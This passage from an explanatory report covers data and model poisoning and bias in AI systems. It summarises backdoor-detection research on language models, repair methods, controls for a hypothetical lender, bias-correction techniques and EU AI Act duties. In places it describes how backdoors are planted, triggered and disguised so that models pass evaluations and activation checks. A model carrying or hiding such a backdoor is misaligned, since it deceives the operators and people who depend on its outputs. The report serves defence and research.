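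Small predictive models take little computing power to train, so a company can also split the data by source and train a model on each part. If 20 workers each label 1,000 complaints, the company can train one model per worker and have the models vote on each new complaint. One dishonest worker can then change only one vote, which cannot overturn a lead of 4, however many labels that worker falsified. But each model learns from only 1,000 records and will probably make more mistakes than a single model trained on all 20,000.

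### TrojAI's search for hidden backdoors

A company that downloads a model has no training data to filter, so it has to examine the model itself. IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence community, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to find out how. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes a series of blind tests that NIST ran.

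For each round, NIST produced clean and backdoored models, published some for practice and kept the rest secret. Four research teams submitted detectors as sealed software packages, and outsiders could enter through a public leaderboard. NIST ran the packages on the secret models without an internet connection, and each detector had to predict without human help whether a model contained a backdoor. The rounds began with image classifiers and later covered malware detectors, game-playing systems and, in 2024, language models. IARPA extended the programme in 2022 to include repairing models.

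The teams developed two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the parameters without running the model. It is fast and worked best on small models when the team had similar models for comparison, but the oddities were fainter in large models. Trigger inversion works backwards from the misbehaviour to the input that causes it. For the office door camera, an investigator would search for the smallest change to a picture that makes the model identify anyone as the finance director. Trigger inversion needs much more computing, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, especially as the models got larger.

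The language-model round in April 2024 included only backdoors whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. An attacker who can try repeatedly may not need such a reliable trigger, so a detector that succeeded in this round might still miss weaker backdoors. Detectors that worked on one kind of model, such as image classifiers, also often failed on another.

In a separate analysis, the programme's evaluators trained probes on 40 language models. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, in this case to tell whether a backdoor is active. The evaluators scored the probes by the chance that one would rate a random input with an active backdoor above a random input without one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The average score for the best-performing layer of each model was 0.935. It was 0.998 for backdoors trained to respond immediately after the trigger and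 0.865 for those trained to respond at any later point. However, the evaluators used the triggers to train the probes. The results show that a backdoor can be detected in a model's internal state, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger would still have to find it.

According to Reese and colleagues, there is still no reliable way to remove a backdoor without damaging the model's normal performance. They also call traditional detection "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for language models, because these models accept so many possible inputs, including abstract ideas as triggers.

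The programme also found that models develop similar weaknesses even when nobody has tampered with them. For example, an image classifier may learn to associate cows with grass, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut as if it were a planted trigger. When a detector finds such a weakness, the fault is real, but it is not evidence of sabotage.

### Microsoft's scanner

Less than two weeks after the date on that report, Microsoft researchers published *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), which describes a way to make the search much smaller. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the researchers found that backdoored models memorise poisoned examples especially well.

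The scanner gives a model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it write under 510 different settings. It then finds strings that recur in the output and adds each one to ordinary prompts, looking for three signs of a trigger: the model processes the string almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and its answer differs from the usual one. Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten best candidates substantially changes what the model does.

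The team tested the scanner on backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 models (88%) that repeated a fixed hostile phrase when triggered, and five of the six that wrote insecure code. In one of those five, the scanner recovered a string that did not resemble the planted trigger but still more than doubled the share of insecure code.

An investigator may need only an approximate trigger to expose a poisoned model. In the smallest model, a single fragment of a five-part trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could activate a backdoor.

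The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small test. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about one chance in 18 of passing it. Bullwinkel and colleagues' claim that the method needs no knowledge of the planted behaviour is only partly true, because the last step measures either how the model's answers change or how much of the code it writes is insecure. Catching a backdoor that slants investment advice would probably require a new measure.

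Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists further limits of the scanner. It needs the model's files, so customers who reach a model only through a supplier's service can't scan it. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and Microsoft has not tested it on models that handle images. The paper adds that the scanner may miss triggers that depend on context, and that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact versions of its trigger.

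*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a model with a context-dependent trigger would leak its poisoned training data. The backdoor activated when users wrote obsessively about fictional franchises such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples from the model related to this theme, and the prompt in that sample would not have activated the backdoor. The researchers used only one sampling setting and didn't run the whole scanner, so the result casts doubt on the scanner's first step but does not measure its detection rate.

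Even knowing what a backdoor does may not be enough to find its trigger. In a post on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety website, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers based on meaning when they already knew the backdoor's behaviour. Their methods worked on toy examples but failed in more realistic settings.

### Searching by trial and error

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) created about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters to compare ways of recovering a trigger. The defender had the parameters and knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for, but had no training data or clean copy of the model. Three automated search methods never found the planted trigger and instead kept finding jailbreaks, which are strings that get past a model's safety training whether or not anyone has poisoned it.

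In a simpler method, researchers tried about 24,000 fragments of text one at a time and ranked them by how often they produced the misbehaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. But the researchers had put the trigger on the list, so they tested only whether a defender would recognise it once it was tried. That is a reasonable shortcut for a trigger made of one fragment, which a search of the whole vocabulary would reach, but not for a long phrase or a topic, which a defender would have to think of first.

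A high rank can also mean little. In one poisoned model, 97% of random fragments produced the unwanted answer. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model this easy to mislead is suspicious in itself, which is a good reason to reject it even if nobody finds a trigger.

### Why good test scores say little about backdoors

A standard evaluation can catch a backdoor only if one of its questions contains the trigger. Suppose a trigger appears by chance in one prompt in a million. A test with 10,000 questions has about a 1% chance of including it, and one wrong answer would lower the score by only 0.01 percentage points. If the trigger is a company's own folder path, a public test almost certainly won't include it.

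In *ToxScreen*, the backdoored models' average accuracy across four standard benchmarks was within about 2.5% of that of models trained on the same data without the poison. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Scores on it moved by up to 10%, falling after attacks that disabled refusals and rising after attacks that slanted opinions. Hughes and colleagues suggest using such shifts as a warning sign, but they found them by comparing each model with a matched clean version, which they acknowledge a real defender won't have.

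Attackers can also train a poisoned model to look normal. The same team planted backdoors while keeping the model's internal activity on clean prompts close to the original's. Attacks meant to slant opinions still worked about 68% of the time in models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. Attacks meant to disable refusals mostly failed, and the 8-billion-parameter models lost much of their general ability. Hiding a backdoor this way therefore has drawbacks, but some attackers could accept them.

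A company can also monitor a model for signs of a backdoor while it is in use. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites tests in which probes detected that a backdoored model was about to misbehave, scoring above 0.99 on the scale TrojAI used. Some of these probes were trained without the trigger. Halloran and Bhatt cite later work showing that such probes are brittle and that their performance depends heavily on how much of the training data was poisoned.

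### Repairing the model

The most reliable repair is to retrain from a trusted starting point without the poisoned examples. *ToxScreen* provides evidence that this works. Hughes and colleagues trained clean models on the same data minus the poison, and no fragment stood out in them as the planted triggers did in the poisoned models. But it is hard to know which examples to leave out and which starting point to trust. If the backdoor came with a downloaded model, the company has to replace that model too. Retraining a fraud detector may take hours, but few companies could afford to pretrain a leading language model again.

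Rollback restores a copy of the model the company saved before the poisoning began. It is much faster than retraining but loses every later improvement, and it works only if the company correctly identifies when the poisoning began. If it began in March, a copy from April will still contain the backdoor. A company that uses a supplier's model can roll back only if the supplier still offers the earlier version.

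Fine-tuning on clean data is cheaper but less dependable, since ordinary post-training removes some backdoors and leaves others. Reese and colleagues note that in the *Sleeper Agents* experiments, training models to resist attacks sometimes taught them to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the bad behaviour. A newer method, targeted latent adversarial training, disturbs the model's internal state to provoke misbehaviour and trains the model to behave well anyway. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that this method improved backdoor removal in the models tested, even when the defenders did not know the trigger.

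Pruning deletes parts of a model in the hope that the backdoor sits in a few of them. It had some success in early image classifiers, where the parts that responded to a trigger were often inactive on clean pictures. In language models, Hughes and colleagues found that deleting half the attention heads, the parts that relate words to one another, cut the success of attacks on refusals from about 21% to 10%, but the models also lost about a quarter of their score on a general-knowledge exam.

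Pruning did worse against backdoors that slanted opinions. Deleting half of the attention heads, or half of another kind of layer, reduced the backdoors' success rate from 46% to about 26%, with a similar loss of general ability. When the researchers deleted 90%, the success rate rose to between 61% and 81%, although the models' exam scores were no better than guessing.

More precise changes to the model might avoid some of this damage. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German when triggered. The models' internal features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but the features that recognised the trigger did not always control the response. Suppressing other features did block the switch, but the researchers found those features using prompts that contained the known trigger.

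### Can poisoning ever be removed?

Developers can remove at least some backdoors from a trained model. Sanderson and colleagues used clean preference training to cut the success of their own backdoors almost to zero. A company can always replace a poisoned model with one trained on clean data. Proving that a repair has worked is harder. Reese and colleagues conclude that repair can reduce the threat, but defenders can't be certain that the model is completely clean.

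If investigators know the trigger, they can at least measure how often the backdoor still works after a repair. If the repaired model behaves properly in 300 independent triggered tests, the backdoor's success rate is probably below 1%, because a model with a 1% rate would pass all 300 only about 5% of the time. Backdoors that work less often take far more testing to detect. The weakest agent backdoor in Hu and colleagues' experiments worked about once in 1,400 attempts, so investigators would need roughly 4,300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work.

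If investigators don't know the trigger, no number of ordinary tests can give them an equivalent figure. A company with good reason to suspect a downloaded model will therefore usually do better to replace it than to repair it, provided it knows more about the replacement's origin.

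## Which controls do organisations use, and what does each one stop?

Organisations usually combine several controls, because each one protects only part of an AI system and most controls against poisoning do nothing about unintended bias. Some controls keep bad data out, while others help a company notice a problem or limit the damage.

A hypothetical mid-sized lender downloads an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters and fine-tunes it on 50,000 past loan applications, each with the decision staff made. It then connects the model to a retrieval store of lending policies, product terms and letters from applicants. The system reads each new application and drafts a decision, which a loan officer approves or changes.

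An attacker could poison this system through the model file, the 50,000 records or the retrieval store. The past decisions may also be unfair even if nobody has tampered with them. The table lists the usual controls against poisoning and what each would do for the lender.

| Control | What it stops | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance records | Nothing directly, but the lender can trace and remove a bad source's records | Events before the records begin | Record-keeping |
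| Hashes and signatures | Changes to a file after somebody has approved it | Poison already in the approved file | Setting up the checks |
| Randomised snapshot timing | Edits timed to fall just before a copy | Edits that nobody notices | Slightly older data |
| Limited write access | Tampering by people without permission | Tampering by people with permission | Slower corrections |
| Supplier checks and contracts | Unannounced changes and some careless suppliers | Faults the supplier doesn't know about | Legal work and a smaller choice of suppliers |
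| Frozen versions with rollback | Malicious or faulty updates | Faults in the frozen version | Delayed improvements |
| Fixed test sets | Updates that make ordinary decisions worse | Backdoors | Experts' time |
| Monitoring | Large faults that would otherwise continue for months | Rare or slow changes | Staff to investigate alerts |
| Limits on what the model may do unaided | Large losses from any kind of fault | Bad advice that staff accept | Staff time on each decision |

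### Provenance records

A provenance record lists where each data item came from, who changed it and when. *AI Data Security* (2025), a joint guide from the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, recommends a signed ledger that people can add to but not alter, so the old version of a record remains after a correction. The company checks the ledger's certificate before each training run and aborts the run if the check fails.

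The ledger wouldn't stop a dishonest contractor from mislabelling applications. But if the lender discovered the fraud a year later, it could identify every record the contractor had labelled and retrain the model without them. Without a ledger, it might have to throw away all 50,000 records.

The lender depends on what the downloaded model's publisher has disclosed, which is often very little. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), a licensing audit, found that only 29.6% of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face named a base model in their metadata, and 7.1% named their training datasets. Fewer than 8% of the models had received a "like", so most are probably little used, and a well-known model may be better documented.

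### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a digital fingerprint of a file, and some image datasets now include these hashes. The holder of a particular key can use a digital signature to vouch for the hash. By checking both, the lender can tell whether someone has replaced the model file on the hub or altered it during the download. The lender would also catch an impostor such as PoisonGPT, provided it checks who signed the file as well as whether the signature is valid.

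*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced software from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, that signs and verifies models of any size. The publisher lists the hashes of all the model's files and signs the list (OpenSSF, 2025). NVIDIA signs every model version in its catalogue this way, and OpenSSF describes a successful experiment with Kaggle, a site where people share models and datasets.

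Companies that use models have made less progress than those that publish them. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, reports that checking signatures when a model goes into service is still a manual job. The check adds little delay if companies calculate the model's hash during the download. In Kliukovkin's tests, this added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, whereas a separate check afterwards added up to 53%.

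A signature protects only the files it covers. Model releases include templates, which are small files that arrange the user's text before the model reads it, but publishers commonly sign the model's parameters and not the templates. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that exploits this gap. Signing the entire release, and checking the signature whenever the model runs, would stop the attack.

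The lender might also run a compressed copy of the model, which needs less memory. A third party has usually made that copy, and the original publisher's signature doesn't cover it. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, studied 198 of the 200 most-downloaded repositories of one popular compressed format on Hugging Face. An outsider could show that nobody had tampered with a copy by repeating the compression and getting an identical file, but none of the 198 repositories recorded enough information to do this.

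That result partly reflects the format, which has no field for the software environment that produced the copy. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce the files in four of the repositories. They could not reproduce any of the main compressed files from the published information alone, but after supplying two missing technical details, they reproduced seven of eight exactly. They also point out that a dishonest third party could sign a backdoored copy as easily as an honest one. The lender can avoid this problem by downloading the signed original and doing the compression itself.

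The lender can't tell from even a complete set of valid signatures whether the original model is clean, and *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) makes the same point about hashes of training data.

Strict hash checks can also discard good data. In 2023, researchers compared a fresh download of a dataset of 3.3 million web images with a copy from 2018. They found that 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash as the originals. Resizing a picture changes its hash, so a company that enforced the check would have lost 1.8 million images, most of them probably harmless.

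### Snapshot timing and write access

Randomised snapshot timing protects against frontrunning, in which an attacker edits a page just before somebody copies it. Only the organisation that makes the copies can introduce this control. Researchers estimate that Wikipedia's volunteers take about 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism. If Wikipedia copied its articles in random order over 24 hours, about 90% of them would be safe from a malicious edit made as the copying began. Holding each copy for a day before releasing it would let volunteers undo about 90% of malicious edits, compared with 50% if copies were held for five minutes. Neither measure helps against an edit that looks correct to a human reviewer.

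The lender has the same weakness if it copies a shared folder into its retrieval store at 6.00 every Friday. An employee could put a false policy in the folder at 5.55 and restore the real one at 6.05. Copying at random times makes this harder. Having somebody review each new document before it enters the store works better, but leaves the assistant slightly out of date.

Few people need permission to change the training records, the store or the assistant's standing instructions. The European standard *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (ETSI, 2025) requires developers to tune models in a separate environment where people have only the access they need. It also recommends logging changes to the instructions. The software has to enforce such rules because people can bypass a review process, as an xAI employee did when editing Grok's instructions in May 2025.

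Access limits don't protect the lender from people who need access to do their jobs. Someone who labels one in every 500 applications controls 100 of the lender's 50,000 records. In the fine-tuning tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor.

Random checks can catch some of this tampering. If a second person rechecks a random 5% of all labels, there is about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) that the sample includes at least one of 50 mislabelled records. But the checker may dismiss a single wrong label as a slip, and clean-label poison would pass the check.

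### Supplier checks and contract terms

The NSA and its partners advise companies to consider requiring suppliers of data and models to certify formally that their systems contain no known compromised data. The certificate has limited value because it covers only known problems, so a supplier that has never checked for poisoned data could honestly sign it.

The publisher of a free open-weight model may not offer even that, and usually has no contract with the companies that download it. ETSI requires a company that uses a poorly documented model to justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and add its own protections. The lender might, for example, scan the model for backdoors and not let it approve loans by itself.

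The lender has more influence over a contractor that labels its records or a vendor that sells it data. A useful contract would make the vendor identify who labelled each record and which model generated any synthetic ones. The generating model matters because traits can pass between models that share a base model, even through data that looks unrelated. The contract could also require notice of changes and make the vendor pay for retraining if its data proves bad. These terms give the lender information it couldn't otherwise get and help with the cost of repairs, but they don't keep poisoned data out.

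### Frozen versions and fixed test sets

A lender that always loads the latest version of a model will also load a malicious update. It can instead specify the version it has tested by its hash and keep its own copy. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters needs 16 gigabytes of storage, so a year of monthly versions would need less than 200 gigabytes.

ETSI recommends that companies be able to restore a known good state. For the lender, that means saving the training records, the instructions and the contents of the retrieval store along with each version of the model. Going back to an earlier model would not remove a false policy that came from the store. A frozen model keeps any faults it already had and misses the publisher's later fixes.

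Before accepting a new version of the model, the lender can test it on a fixed set of applications that it never uses for training. Suppose the set contains 2,000 applications on which experienced staff have agreed the right decision. An update leaves accuracy at 92%, but when the lender compares the two versions' answers one by one, it finds that 30 correct decisions have become wrong and 30 wrong ones have become correct. If 25 of the 30 new errors are rejections of women, the lender has found a problem that the overall accuracy figure didn't show.

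ETSI requires companies to re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use, and NSA and its partners consider testing necessary whenever new data or user feedback enters a model. Preparing the test takes the most work. One person spending 15 minutes on each application would need 500 hours to decide the correct answers for 2,000 applications, and the total would rise if several people assessed each one.

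The staff who maintain the training records shouldn't be able to set the answers used in the test, or an insider could put the same wrong answers in both the training and test data. The test also won't reveal a backdoor unless it happens to contain the trigger.

### Monitoring and limits on the model

Once the system is in use, the lender can track its results and investigate sudden changes. ETSI requires companies to log what the system and its users do, and recommends analysing the logs for signs of data poisoning and other faults. Those logs will contain applicants' personal data, which the lender must protect.

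Monitoring works best for large changes. Suppose the lender handles 1,000 applications a week and normally approves half of them. Chance alone will typically move the weekly approval rate by about 1.6 percentage points. A backdoor that turned five rejections a week into approvals would move it by only 0.5 points, so the lender would be unlikely to notice.

The NSA and its partners suggest that a slow change is more likely to be drift, in which new data stops resembling the training data, and that an abrupt change is more likely to be an attack. This is a weak guide because drift can also be abrupt, as in their own example of a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres.

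Limiting what the model may do on its own reduces the damage from poisoning, however the poison got in. If the lender lets the model approve up to 20 loans a day by itself, each for no more than $2,000, fraudulent loans approved automatically through a backdoor could cost the lender at most $40,000 a day. ETSI also requires companies to give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems. For example, the lender's assistant might need to read a customer's payment history but not change a bank account number.

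If loan officers spend ten minutes checking each of 1,000 drafts a week, the checks take about 167 hours of staff time, which is more than four full-time jobs. The lender may be tempted to shorten the checks, but a loan officer who approves every draft provides no protection.

### Finding and correcting bias

None of these controls would correct unfair decisions in the lender's own past records. The lender first has to measure the model's errors for each group, which is hard when a group is small. Suppose its test set has 1,800 applicants from a larger group and 200 from a smaller one, and the model is wrong for 10% of the larger group and 15% of the smaller. The margin of error on that 5-point gap is also about 5 points, so the gap might be due to chance. With 800 applicants from the smaller group, the margin would fall below 3 points.

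If the gap is real, changing the model's target may remove most of it, as it did in the manufacturer's trial of the hospital software. The lender could train its model on whether borrowers repaid their loans instead of whether staff approved the applications, but it would have no repayment records for the people it had turned down.

Another option is to keep the same records but give some of them more weight in training. Suppose staff approved 18,000 of 30,000 men (60%) and 9,000 of 20,000 women (45%), or 54% of everyone. The method, called reweighing, sets the weight of each combination of gender and decision as follows:

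weight = number of records expected if gender made no difference ÷ actual number of records

If gender had made no difference, staff would have approved 54% of the women, or 10,800. They approved 9,000, so each approved woman gets a weight of 10,800 ÷ 9,000 = 1.2.

| | Approved | Weight | Rejected | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 18,000 | 0.90 | 12,000 | 1.15 |
| Women | 9,000 | 1.20 | 11,000 | 0.84 |

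With these weights, the approval rate in the training data is 54% for both groups. Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders, who developed the method, reported in 2012 that it could reduce discrimination with little loss of accuracy. But reweighing assumes that the original difference was unfair. If the men who applied were better able to repay, it would overcorrect. It also can't identify the women whom staff wrongly rejected, so it reduces the weight of every rejected woman's record.

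A lender whose model scores applicants can also adjust the pass mark after training. Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro showed in 2016 how to choose a threshold for each group so that particular error rates are equal across groups. Suppose the pass mark is 70, and 80% of qualified men score above it but only 70% of qualified women do. If lowering the women's pass mark to 65 lets 80% of qualified women through, the lender has closed that gap without retraining the model.

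The lender would probably also accept more unqualified women. It would have to know who was qualified, and it would have to use gender in every decision, which discrimination law may forbid. A model that outputs only "approve" or "reject" has no score to adjust.

### Human review and appeals

There is only weak evidence that having a person approve every decision protects against bias. The doctors in the hospital study corrected little of the software's bias. In a 2022 paper, Ben Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are generally unable to carry out the oversight that such policies require.

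ETSI requires companies that rely on human oversight to verify the technical measures that support it. The lender could also test its reviewers by adding 50 deliberately wrong drafts to their work each month and counting how many they correct. If they correct only 10, the lender shouldn't treat their review as a safeguard.

Appeals correct errors only for people who appeal. Suppose a lender's model wrongly rejects 100 men and 100 women, and 30 of the men but only 10 of the women appeal. Even if every appeal succeeds, 70 men and 90 women remain wrongly rejected, so the appeals process has created a gap between men and women. The lender can reduce this gap by also reviewing a random sample of rejections that nobody appealed. Retraining on successful appeals without that sample would teach the model mostly about the kinds of people who appeal.

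### Where security and fairness conflict

Some controls against poisoning can make bias worse. NSA and its partners recommend both removing statistically unusual records before training and using representative data, but these aims can conflict. Suppose the lender's filter removes the 1,000 most unusual of its 50,000 records. Seasonal workers, whose incomes vary through the year, account for 1,500 of the 50,000 records and 300 of those removed. They lose 20% of their records, while everyone else loses 1.4%. The lender should count removals by group and have someone examine the unusual records before it deletes anything.

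Filters for offensive text have a similar effect on minority dialects. In 2021 Jesse Dodge and colleagues examined C4, a large public dataset of web text that excludes pages containing words on a banned list. They found that this filter removed text in African American English and Hispanic-aligned English much more often than text in White-aligned English. Such filtering may also make a dialect easier to poison, because it leaves less clean text for an attacker to outweigh.

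Voting can also exclude information about minority groups. NSA and its partners suggest training several models and using the majority result, or trusting web content only if it appears on many sites. If the lender trained one model per branch and only one branch served many recent immigrants, the other models would outvote the only one trained on many such customers.

Conversely, reweighing can magnify the effect of poisoned records. Suppose staff approved 50 of 500 applicants from a small group, when the overall approval rate of 54% would have meant 270. Each of those 50 approvals then gets a weight of 5.4, so ten poisoned records among them count as much as 54 records with a weight of 1. The lender should check heavily weighted records more carefully than others.

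Access limits can prevent bias testing. NSA and its partners recommend masking or anonymising sensitive attributes, but testers can't compare error rates by ethnicity or disability if the lender has hidden those details. One solution is for a small, separate team to hold the group data. The testers send the team the model's decisions with a reference number for each applicant, and the team returns only the error rates for each group. The team must be careful with very small groups, because a table showing one rejection out of one applicant reveals that person's result.

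### What the main guidance requires

Most of these controls appear in published guidance, none of which binds the lender by itself. Besides the joint guide and the ETSI standard, the best-known texts are a British code of practice, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, a list of risks from the non-profit security foundation OWASP, and MITRE's ATLAS catalogue of attacks.

| Text | What is specific about it | Does it cover bias? | Who has to follow it? |
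|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Data Security*, May 2025 | Practical advice on data, including ledgers, hashes and web datasets | Yes, as a source of inaccuracy | Nobody |
| UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, January 2025 | 13 principles covering a system's whole life | No | Nobody |
| ETSI EN 304 223, December 2025 | Detailed requirements for developers, operators and data custodians | No | Companies that claim to meet it or promise to by contract |
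| ISO/IEC 42001, December 2023 | A management system that outside auditors can certify | Yes, through assessments of the effects on people | Companies that seek certification or promise it by contract |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, 2025 edition | A ranked list of risks, with data and model poisoning fourth | Mainly as a result of attacks | Nobody |
| MITRE ATLAS, which MITRE revises regularly | Attack methods, real cases and countermeasures | No | Nobody |

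CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) only encourages federal agencies, defence companies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the joint guide. Vassilev and colleagues state that NIST's taxonomy of attacks creates neither a legal requirement nor a legal defence. Following it therefore wouldn't by itself be enough for a company to defeat a lawsuit.

The ETSI standard is the most useful of these texts for assigning responsibility. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* explains that the standard builds on the British code and on earlier guidelines from the UK's cybersecurity centre and CISA. Under the standard's definitions, a company that adapts a model is a developer, one that puts a model into service is a system operator, and one that controls the data is a data custodian. The lender is all three, so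 it can't assume that the model's publisher will carry out the developer's duties.

The standard also separates requirements, marked "shall", from recommendations, marked "should". Logging and supplier checks are requirements, for example, while the ability to restore a known good state is a recommendation. A supplier could meet every requirement without having that ability, so a lender that needs it would need to put it in the contract.

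National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the ETSI text and withdraw any conflicting standards. The deadline put no duty on companies. EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the Estonian edition, lists no related directive or regulation. iTeh Standards' *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2026) records Slovenia's adoption in January 2026. Neither shows how many companies follow the standard.

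Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 is easier to verify, because an outside auditor issues the certificate. But the auditor examines how a company manages its AI, so a well-managed supplier can still unknowingly pass on a poisoned model. The lender should ask which parts of the supplier's business the certificate covers, and still run its own tests.

Some of the advice may already be out of date. In May 2025, the NSA and its partners recommended adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples, so that the model would "forget" them. Fine-tuning experiments that Souly and colleagues published five months later cast doubt on this. Clean data did help when the model was trained on it after all the poisoned data, but the lender can't arrange that order unless it already knows which records are poisoned.

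## What do laws and regulators require?

Laws against discrimination already apply to decisions a company makes with software, including software it bought. Few laws mention data poisoning. The main one that does is the European Union's AI Act, and its requirement to resist poisoning does not apply until December 2027.

### Data and security duties in the EU AI Act

The AI Act came into force in August 2024 and puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. One annex lists high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, assessing a person's creditworthiness and prioritising emergency patients. Another covers AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices and lifts.

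Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A company that uses a system is a deployer and has lighter duties, such as human oversight and keeping logs. The lender that fine-tuned its own loan model is both provider and deployer. A company that buys a high-risk system can become its provider by putting its own name on it or substantially modifying it.

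Under Article 10 of the Act, providers must examine their training and test data for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to illegal discrimination, and must take appropriate measures against them. The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the amended text. The article covers the main causes of unintended bias. Providers must consider what their data are supposed to measure. The hospital software failed on this point because it treated cost as a measure of illness. The data must also represent the people concerned well enough, and providers must watch for outputs that influence later inputs, as patrol decisions influence crime records.

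The article sets no numerical test like the four-fifths rule. It also requires data to be free of errors only "to the best extent possible", so a few bad records do not by themselves put a provider in breach.

Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to manipulation of training data ("data poisoning" in the Act) or of pre-trained components ("model poisoning"). It is unclear how far this covers insiders. A contractor with permission to label records may not count as an unauthorised third party, but the passage on poisoning does not repeat that limit.

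A separate paragraph covers unintentional errors and faults, which providers need to address as well as deliberate attacks. Machine-learning researchers tend to treat the two together, and *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that a model's outputs can change for adversarial or non-adversarial reasons.

Many systems that an attacker might want to poison are not high-risk under the Act. The Act excludes fraud detection from its credit-scoring category, so Article 15(5) would not normally apply to the fraud detector at the bank where the insider mislabelled payments. It also does not apply to an ordinary customer-service chatbot.

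Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025. Those with the most capable models must protect them with adequate cybersecurity. *Article 101* of the EU AI Act caps fines for general-purpose model developers at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026.

### When the EU duties begin

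The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards and national authorities that companies needed were not ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed the duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the list of high-risk uses, including those for hiring and lending, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

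If a hiring system is on the market before 2 December 2027, the duties apply to it only after a significant change to its design. The Act's recitals liken this to a change that the provider did not foresee in its original assessment. That test is hard to apply to older systems, because their providers never had to make such an assessment, and it is unclear whether retraining on a new year's data would count. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody changes them.

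The amendments also affect suppliers. The provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with each company that supplies a model or component for it, setting out the information and technical access the provider will receive. The agreement could help the lender learn how a supplier chose its training data. Free, open-source components are exempt, except for general-purpose models. On a literal reading, the lender would need an agreement with the publisher of its free open-weight model, and the publisher may not want to sign one.

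If a high-risk system also falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers software and connected devices, and meets that law's conditions, it counts as complying with the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act. According to the Cyber Resilience Act's recitals, manufacturers should still assess the risk of data poisoning.

### Sensitive data for bias testing

EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of data that a company may need for bias testing, such as ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation. Age and gender are ordinary personal data. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (Van Bekkum, 2024) analyses the EU AI Act's original exception for bias testing, which covered only providers of high-risk systems. The 2026 amendments moved the exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to other AI systems.

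A company may use the exception only if testing is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must restrict and document access, keep the data from other parties, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Read literally, the ban on sharing prevents a company from handing the records to an outside auditor, so an internal team would have to run the tests. After deleting the data, the company will need group data again to test the next version of the model.

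Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to test for bias. Article 4a permits other companies to test but does not itself require anyone to.

### Fines under the AI Act

The maximum fine for breaching a provider's or deployer's duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 99 Penalties*, which reproduces the original text. For smaller companies, the maximum is the lower of the two, and the 2026 amendments extend this to "small mid-caps", firms that have just outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise. A company with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €3 million if it qualifies as a small mid-cap and up to €15 million if not. The amendments also allow fines for companies that fail to sign the required supplier agreements. When setting a fine, authorities consider whether the breach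 was negligent and what the company did to reduce the harm.

### US discrimination law and the federal retreat

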